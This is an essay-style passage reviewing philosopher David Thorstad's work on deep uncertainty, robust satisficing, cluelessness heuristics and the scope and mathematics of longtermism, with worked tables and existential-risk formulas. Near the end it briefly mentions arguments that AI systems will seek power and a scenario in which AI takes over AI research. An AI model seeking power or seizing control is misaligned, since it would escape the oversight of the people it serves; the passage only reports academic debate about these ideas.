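Someone who values robustness could instead follow Starr's proposal and choose the policy that is best on the most probability functions. Mogensen and Thorstad respond with an analogy to voting. Starr's rule works like plurality voting, in which each voter picks one favourite, while robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable.

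In their example, 40% of voters favour a carbon tax and 60% favour a hybrid of tax and subsidy, so the hybrid wins. If a second hybrid with a different level of subsidy is added, the 60% split evenly between the two hybrids. The tax then wins with 40% to 30% for each hybrid, even though support for it hasn't grown.

The same can happen inside a representor. Suppose that 100 functions give these expected utilities:

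| | 30 functions | 30 functions | 40 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| First hybrid | 75 | 90 | 60 |
| Second hybrid | 90 | 75 | 60 |

The scores under three rules are then:

| Number of functions on which the policy | Tax and first hybrid only | Tax, first hybrid and second hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| is the best available | 40, 60 | 40, 30, 30 |
| has a regret of 12 or less | 40, 60 | 40, 30, 30 |
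| has an expected utility of 70 or more | 40, 60 | 40, 60, 60 |

A new option can change a policy's score under a limit on regret, but not under a fixed threshold of 70, where the score depends only on the policy's own expected utilities. On the first 30 functions, for example, the first hybrid has no regret until the second is added, and then has a regret of 15. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject RAND's standard regret-based definition of robustness and recommend a fixed threshold. They think vote-splitting matters even more here than in elections, because analysts can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

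Lempert and his colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad give this reason much less weight, and add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If a runaway greenhouse effect were already unavoidable, failing to prevent it would add nothing to any policy's regret, but the effect would still be a catastrophe.

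They concede that approval voting may be worse than methods they did not examine, some of which need no threshold, and they regard this as the strongest obstacle to their case. A fixed threshold also does not measure how badly a policy fails. A policy that is disastrous on nine functions and satisfactory on 91 would beat one that is satisfactory on 90 and falls just short on the other ten, which is an odd result for a rule meant to guard against catastrophe.

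### Getting out of bed

In *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), Thorstad and Mogensen considered much smaller decisions. They started from the longtermist claim that, in most cases, the vast majority of an option's expected value comes from its effects on the long-term future. People are usually clueless about those effects. Getting up early might make a philosopher more productive, and a future leader might read the work, but nobody can say whether that would make the world better. It then seems that people either cannot tell how to act rationally or could do so only after an absurd amount of thought.

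Thorstad and Mogensen rejected several ways out:

- Gathering more evidence is itself an action with unknown long-term effects, and it takes even more effort.
- Precise probabilities would make the choice depend on whether getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ or a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing a catastrophe, a difference nobody can detect. Ignoring tiny probabilities requires similarly fine judgements about which are tiny enough.
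- The unknown effects might cancel out, but exact symmetry would be a remarkable coincidence when people usually have some evidence on each side.
- Representors do not help either. Under Liberal, for example, a clueless person may go to work or spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) was similarly pessimistic about the available rules. He argued that longtermists have no compelling decision theory that takes their uncertainty seriously and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruists.

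The joint paper's solution was to move from substantive to procedural rationality, which concerns how people should make up their minds. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and model the long-term effects in detail. Someone with $500 to give should leave the choice to a larger organisation if possible, and otherwise use rougher models. Someone deciding whether to get up should choose quickly and ignore the distant future.

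Thinking takes effort, and simple rules sometimes predict better than complicated ones. Both are common reasons for using heuristics, and both support these verdicts. The expected squared error of a statistical model is the sum of its squared bias, its variance (how much its predictions change when it is fitted to new data) and noise that no model can remove. Leaving out the noise, a simple model with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an error of 5, while a complex one with a bias of 1 and a variance of 9 has an error of 10. Models of the far future need many variables and untested assumptions, and nobody can check their predictions against results.

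This explains why ignoring the far future might be sensible, but does not show that it is. If long-term effects make up nearly all the value of a choice, a rule that ignores them is good only if it does well in the long term, and people are clueless about that too. Thorstad and Mogensen relied on the intuition that their verdicts about the three cases are correct. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) later used simulated agents to test the related idea that people do better by acting on their best guesses, because the debate had stalled at an exchange of intuitions.

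The paper was also more helpful to longtermists than Thorstad's later work. It defended the claim about long-term value against two objections, whereas "The scope of longtermism" argued that long-term effects dominate in far fewer cases.

### Heuristics for institutions, and the missing track record

Thorstad returned to deep uncertainty in a solo paper, *General-purpose institutional decision-making heuristics*, which the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* accepted in August 2022 and published in 2025. Researchers had mostly found that institutions use very specific heuristics. Cisco, for instance, would only buy companies with at most 75 employees, at least 75% of them engineers. Thorstad argued that Robust Decision Making and similar methods are heuristics that many kinds of institution can use.

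Although the methods are elaborate, they have four features that Thorstad took to be typical of heuristics. Analysts who use them leave out much of the available information, draw only some of the conclusions it would support, combine the search for options with the choice between them, and pay close attention to how they build their models. Thorstad added that the methods suit institutions, which have more resources than individuals, deliberate in groups, learn their methods instead of inheriting them through evolution, and often face high stakes. The planners of the Thames Estuary 2100 project used ideas of this kind to decide how to protect London from floods for a century. The city might flood if they built the defences too low, but building them too high would waste billions of pounds.

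On this interpretation, the methods are compatible with expected utility as an account of which actions are right. Thorstad could say that an act is right if it maximises expected utility, and that institutions often do best by that standard without trying to calculate it. This is a good answer to anyone who asks why they should not just maximise expected utility, but it assumes that there are expected utilities to maximise. The reply about sample spaces in *Tough enough?*, however, relied on the view that the evidence sometimes supports no precise probabilities.

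The two papers also differ about evidence. In the earlier one, Mogensen and Thorstad pointed out that a heuristic needs a record of success, and that nobody has seen the long-run results of policies chosen by these new methods. If people knew which procedures worked in the long run, they would not be so deeply uncertain. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore treated robust satisficing mainly as a principle to be judged by intuition and argument, though they left room for indirect evidence.

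In *General-purpose institutional decision-making heuristics*, Thorstad appealed to the methods' "track records in successfully confronting the problems facing institutional decisionmakers", but gave few details. He also cited the mixed results of traditional methods under deep uncertainty. The earlier paper had already explained that such results are not enough, because they count against traditional methods without favouring any particular new one.

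The difference is partly in timescale. An oil company can learn within a few decades whether scenario planning led to good investments, and Thorstad's case is reasonable for decisions like that. The earlier doubt still applies to policies meant to protect people centuries from now.

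## From papers on longtermism to posts on the blog

In the paper on clueless agents, Thorstad and Mogensen defended the claim that long-term effects make up most of the expected value of most choices. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad asks how many choices this is true of. Some longtermists think it is true of nearly all choices. Nick Beckstead has extended the claim to global health, and Owen Cotton-Barratt to what people should talk about at dinner. Thorstad thinks it holds in some cases, but in far fewer than many longtermists suppose.

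Thorstad splits the expected value of each option into a short-term part and a long-term part, both measured against a baseline such as doing nothing. An option swamps the short term if its expected long-term benefits exceed the size of any option's expected short-term effects, good or bad. His restricted thesis is true of a decision if the best option overall swamps the short term and is close to the best for the long term. Suppose a clinic would do 100 units of good soon and 20 later, while an asteroid survey would do 1 soon and 500 later. The survey is the better choice, and it swamps the short term because its 500 units of long-term good exceed the clinic's 100 units of short-term good.

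This leaves out cases where one option, perhaps economic growth, is best for both periods. Thorstad focuses on swamping because it would most change what people ought to do, and because longtermists need very large stakes to argue that the far future outweighs people's other duties.

### Three scope-limiting factors

Scope-limiting factors are features of decisions that reduce the number of cases in which long-term effects dominate. Thorstad describes three: rapid diminution, washing out and option unawareness.

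Rapid diminution means that the probability of a long-term effect falls faster than its size grows. If an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is below one in a million. The chance of saving billions of lives is so small that multiplying it by billions still gives a negligible expected value.

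Thorstad's evidence that many actions are like this comes from persistence studies, a field that looks for historical events with lasting effects. The United States bombed Japan and Vietnam heavily. Half a century later, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas it had bombed most and least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison between areas, because a city that stays ten years behind its old path of growth will also regain its old population.

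Some effects do seem to have lasted. The plough may have increased the division of labour between men and women, and the African slave trade may have reduced trust in the regions it hit hardest. Thorstad points out that these findings are few, that researchers dispute many of them, and that most of the events also had enormous effects at the time.

Washing out means that possible good and bad effects largely cancel in expectation. Rome's sack of Carthage changed Western history, but even now it is hard to say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad argues that people who know almost nothing about an action's long-term value should treat benefits and harms as equally likely, and that weak evidence should not move them far from that view.

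He borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. If the initial distribution is normal and centred on zero, with variance *σ*², and a forecast has errors with variance *s*², people should multiply the forecast by 1/(1 + *s*²/*σ*²). When the two variances are equal, a forecast of 1,000 lives saved should count as 500. When the variance of the errors is 99 times that of the initial distribution, it should count as ten.

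Thorstad gives three reasons to expect large errors. There are few studies of forecasts made even 20 or 30 years ahead, and their results are mixed. Most experts refuse to forecast centuries ahead. Value also depends on many things. For example, bed nets prevent malaria deaths, but they also affect population, economic growth and what governments provide.

Washing out does not require the unknown effects to cancel exactly, unlike the idea that Thorstad and Mogensen had rejected. But if the effects cancel only partly, some of the forecast benefit remains. A forecast of 10¹³ lives divided by a million is still ten million lives, so washing out defeats the largest forecasts only if their errors are correspondingly large.

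Option unawareness concerns which choices people know they have. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness, on exactly the right days, would improve the course of history. A donor with $5,000 to spend on childhood blindness doesn't know about this option, and is really choosing among half a dozen well-known charities. If swamping options are rare, those six probably don't include one, although a list of every physically possible use of the money might. This argument depends less on evidence about the world than on the view in decision theory that people's options include only what they are suitably aware of.

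### The asteroid survey and the philanthropist

Thorstad concedes that the restricted thesis may have been true when Congress funded the Space Guard Survey in the 1990s. The survey cost $70 million and mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. None of the three factors applies strongly here, because extinction would be permanent, astronomers can predict impacts unusually well, and Congress already knew of the option.

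The paper puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life, assuming 10¹³ future lives and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction. But it seems to leave out how rare such impacts are, with one about every 6,000 centuries. Including that gives about 1,700 expected lives at $42,000 each, which is more than the several thousand dollars a good health charity needs to save a life. However, 10¹³ is the lowest estimate in a range that goes up to 10⁵⁵. With 10¹⁵ future lives, the cost falls to $420, so the concession still holds on most estimates, provided that a warning would help people survive.

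Thorstad thinks that engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence are much less favourable cases, because there is less evidence about them and attempts to help may backfire. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI hoping to make the industry safer, but they may have helped to fund a company that will build dangerous systems.

On the EA Forum in 2025, a commenter objected that Greaves and MacAskill had refuted the paper before Thorstad wrote it. They had argued that giving to asteroid monitoring does more good in the long term than giving to the best health charity does in the short term. If so, that one option is enough, because a donor deciding where to give a dollar can always choose asteroid monitoring, however many other options wash out.

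Others in the thread answered that longtermists mostly fund other work, especially on AI, so asteroids were a safe example standing in for a much more doubtful practice. One added that asteroid monitoring may already have enough money, and that it protects less if AI is likely to destroy humanity soon. The commenter accepted these last two points as reasonable grounds for doubting the premise, but replied that they were not in Thorstad's paper.

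The objection is right about philanthropists who are free to support any cause. Thorstad had already said, when he presented *The scope of longtermism* at the 2021 workshop, that the scope probably includes them. The objection does not apply to the donor who has already decided to spend $5,000 on blindness, or to a health ministry choosing between vaccines. How narrow the scope is therefore depends partly on how much people treat as settled when they choose.

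The objection can be extended to almost any choice. Someone choosing a breakfast cereal could buy a cheaper one and donate the difference to reducing existential risk. If such donations were ten or twenty orders of magnitude better than anything else, the distant future would dominate even this choice. To resist that conclusion, Thorstad needs a separate argument that reducing existential risk is not astronomically valuable.

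### Why high risk can lower the value of reducing it

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, supplies one, using models that come largely from the philosopher Toby Ord. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and all later ones, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, whatever *r* is. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to prevent but less future to save, and the two effects cancel.

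If the cut is permanent, the gain is *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*, so high risk makes it smaller. The same happens with a cut in this century alone if later centuries are worth more. For *f* = 0.1, the results are:

| | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 4*v* | 499*v* |
| Gain from cutting this century's risk by 10% | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Gain from cutting every century's risk by 10% | 0.56*v* | 55.6*v* |
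| Gain from cutting this century's risk by 10%, if the *n*th century is worth *n* times *v* | 0.5*v* | 50*v* |

A tenth of a century of human life is still very valuable, and Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be well worth funding. But he denies that it is so valuable that tiny reductions outweigh everything else. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its level would be worth a trillionth of a century of human life, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

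### The time of perils

Many longtermists believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad argues that their best way to keep both beliefs is the time of perils hypothesis, the claim that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If risk is *r* for *N* centuries and *q* in every later century, the gain from cutting this century's risk becomes

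*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 16*v*. (Thorstad's draft gives 160 centuries in the text, but 16 in its table and formula.) If risk in those two centuries were only 0.2%, the same cut would be worth 0.2*v*. A short time of perils therefore reverses the earlier result, so that higher risk now makes prevention more valuable. Prevention is worth much less if the time of perils is long, because humanity would probably not survive it. If the 20% risk lasted ten centuries, the gain would be 2.8*v*, and if it lasted fifty, the gain would be back to 0.1*v*.

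Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting risk to fall so far:

- Humanity may become wiser. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude. Uniting countries that each hold at least 5% of the world's population, for example, would make their governments care about at most twenty times as many people.
- Richer societies may spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which they eventually do, and Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments available. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who think risk is high blame new technology, and it assumes that societies allocate resources optimally.
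- Humans may settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at one in ten thousand this century and the total at one in six. Settlements in our own solar system would do little against engineered pandemics or hostile AI.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a serious gap, since many of Thorstad's opponents think AI is one of the main sources of risk.

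The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has given the best reply, which is that the hypothesis need not be probable, because even a 1% chance that the stakes are enormous makes them enormous in expectation. This works only for extreme versions of the hypothesis. A 1% chance of the 16*v* in the example adds just 0.16*v*. But if risk later falls to one in a hundred million per century, the gain is about 1.6 million *v*, and 1% of that is 16,000*v*.

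Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answered that the extreme versions combine several bold claims. They require risk to be perhaps 10–20% this century, fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million or a billion years. Thorstad thinks it is not obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. People can invent endless scenarios with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator called Carol tortures everybody for a very long time, and most must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another.

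In a comment on *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Chappell replied that such scenarios are far less credible than a time of perils, and that the 1% was only meant to illustrate how expected value works. He added that the published paper called the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", as if that were enough to rule it out. Chappell is right that an inconclusive argument can leave a probability large enough to matter, but that probability needs support, as Thorstad says. If it is 10⁻⁵, the extreme version would still add 16*v*, while at 10⁻¹⁵ it would add practically nothing. Neither of them has shown which figure is closer to the truth.

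Thorstad's planned book, *Beyond Longtermism*, is meant to make this kind of reply harder to defend. In a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes", each chapter of the case against longtermism should remove some orders of magnitude from the value of longtermist projects. Someone who answers every challenge with another small probability must then multiply them all. The book was still a manuscript in December 2025, and Thorstad had warned a year earlier that a blog series about it might have to wait for the sake of potential publishers.

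### From paper to series

Thorstad regards the papers as better work than the blog, and writes series about them to make them more accessible. These were the links as of December 2024:

| Paper | Series on the blog | State of the series |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk, low reward" | "Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils" (the paper's earlier title) | Complete, nine parts |
| "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk" | Same title | Complete, five parts |
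| "Against the singularity hypothesis" | Same title | Six parts |
| "The scope of longtermism" | Same title | Three parts, covering about half the paper |
| "What power-seeking theorems do not show" | Same title | Planned for 2025 |

The "Mistakes" paper builds on the model above. An earlier version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), argued that longtermists confuse risk over the whole future with risk in a shorter period, ignore the other risks that remain after they prevent one, and neglect how populations actually change. The first mistake can be large. If risk is 20% a century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries, and removing this century's risk entirely raises that to only 13%.

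The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, called Thorstad's objections consistently thoughtful but disagreed with them. The dispute is again about small probabilities. In a passage Thorstad quotes, the blogger gives a 0.01% chance to a future of 10⁵² happy people, which leaves so many expected lives that dividing the number by a hundred makes no practical difference.

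In "Against the singularity hypothesis", Thorstad argues that nobody has adequately supported the assumption that self-improving AI would keep becoming more intelligent at an accelerating rate. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which makes it easier to believe that they could speed up their own improvement. But Thorstad doubts that this growth would keep accelerating until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and their growing role in research does not show that it would.

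### Academic habits and their critics

Thorstad tries to argue from premises that longtermists accept. He rejects pure time preference and the view that only people who will exist anyway matter, although either would make his conclusions easier to reach. He aims to show that even someone with a fairly traditional consequentialist outlook can remain unconvinced by longtermism.

Thorstad also chooses which arguments to criticize largely by whether their defenders have published in leading journals or conferences. In 2024 Jonas Hallgren, a reader who works on AI safety, complained that the power-seeking paper ignored later work, including an argument that natural selection will favour power-seeking AI. Thorstad answered that a good paper treats one topic in depth, that the natural selection argument was a different one, and that he would be happy to discuss it once it appeared in a good enough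 venue. He acknowledged that academics gain little by answering arguments that haven't appeared in such venues.

This is a sensible way to choose topics for papers but a poor guide to which arguments are sound, especially in a field where much of the work first appears online. Thorstad does not follow it strictly on the blog. In the series "Exaggerating the risks", he has discussed a report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and, in 2025 and 2026, the forecasts behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years.

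Thorstad's third habit is to leave his own probability estimates out of his papers, which is part of what Chappell objected to. Thorstad replied that academic readers already know uncertainty matters, and that referees would make him remove any figure he had not justified in the paper. When he calls an argument inconclusive, he wants readers to decide for themselves how probable its conclusion is. He tries to be more precise when he writes for effective altruists. His reply explains the papers' wording, but readers still cannot learn from them whether a time of perils is improbable enough to ignore.

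### Posts without a paper behind them

Much of the blog does not come from Thorstad's own papers. The series "Billionaire philanthropy" discusses how rich donors make their money and how much influence they should have in a democracy. "Human biodiversity" is about race science in and around effective altruism. Other series cover papers by other philosophers and the possible harms of reducing existential risk, such as surveillance.

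Some of these posts rely on a different kind of evidence. One reader called a post about the blogger Scott Alexander unfair because it opened with an allegedly leaked private email. Thorstad replied that the email was one of several sources, that the post had described it as alleged, and that Alexander had declined to comment on whether it was authentic. Thorstad's research in philosophy cannot settle whether the post was fair.

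The connection with bounded rationality is harder to establish. A note about Thorstad on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page for *Essays on Longtermism* lists bounded rationality and global priorities research as separate interests. The clearest link is in published work, where Thorstad and Mogensen explicitly used procedural rationality to answer a problem about longtermism. Thorstad makes a smaller link in a footnote to the scope paper, which separates whether a donor ought to treat those seventeen children from whether the donor should attempt the calculation that would identify them. This resembles the level separation in *Inquiry Under Bounds*, though Thorstad does not cite the book there.

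The models in "High risk, low reward" use ordinary expected value and do not rely on a theory of limited agents. The blog's "Epistemics" series, on how a community forms its beliefs, is close in subject to the book and includes posts on peer review, expertise and the use of examples. Thorstad's study of inquiry may have led him to these topics, but this is an inference.
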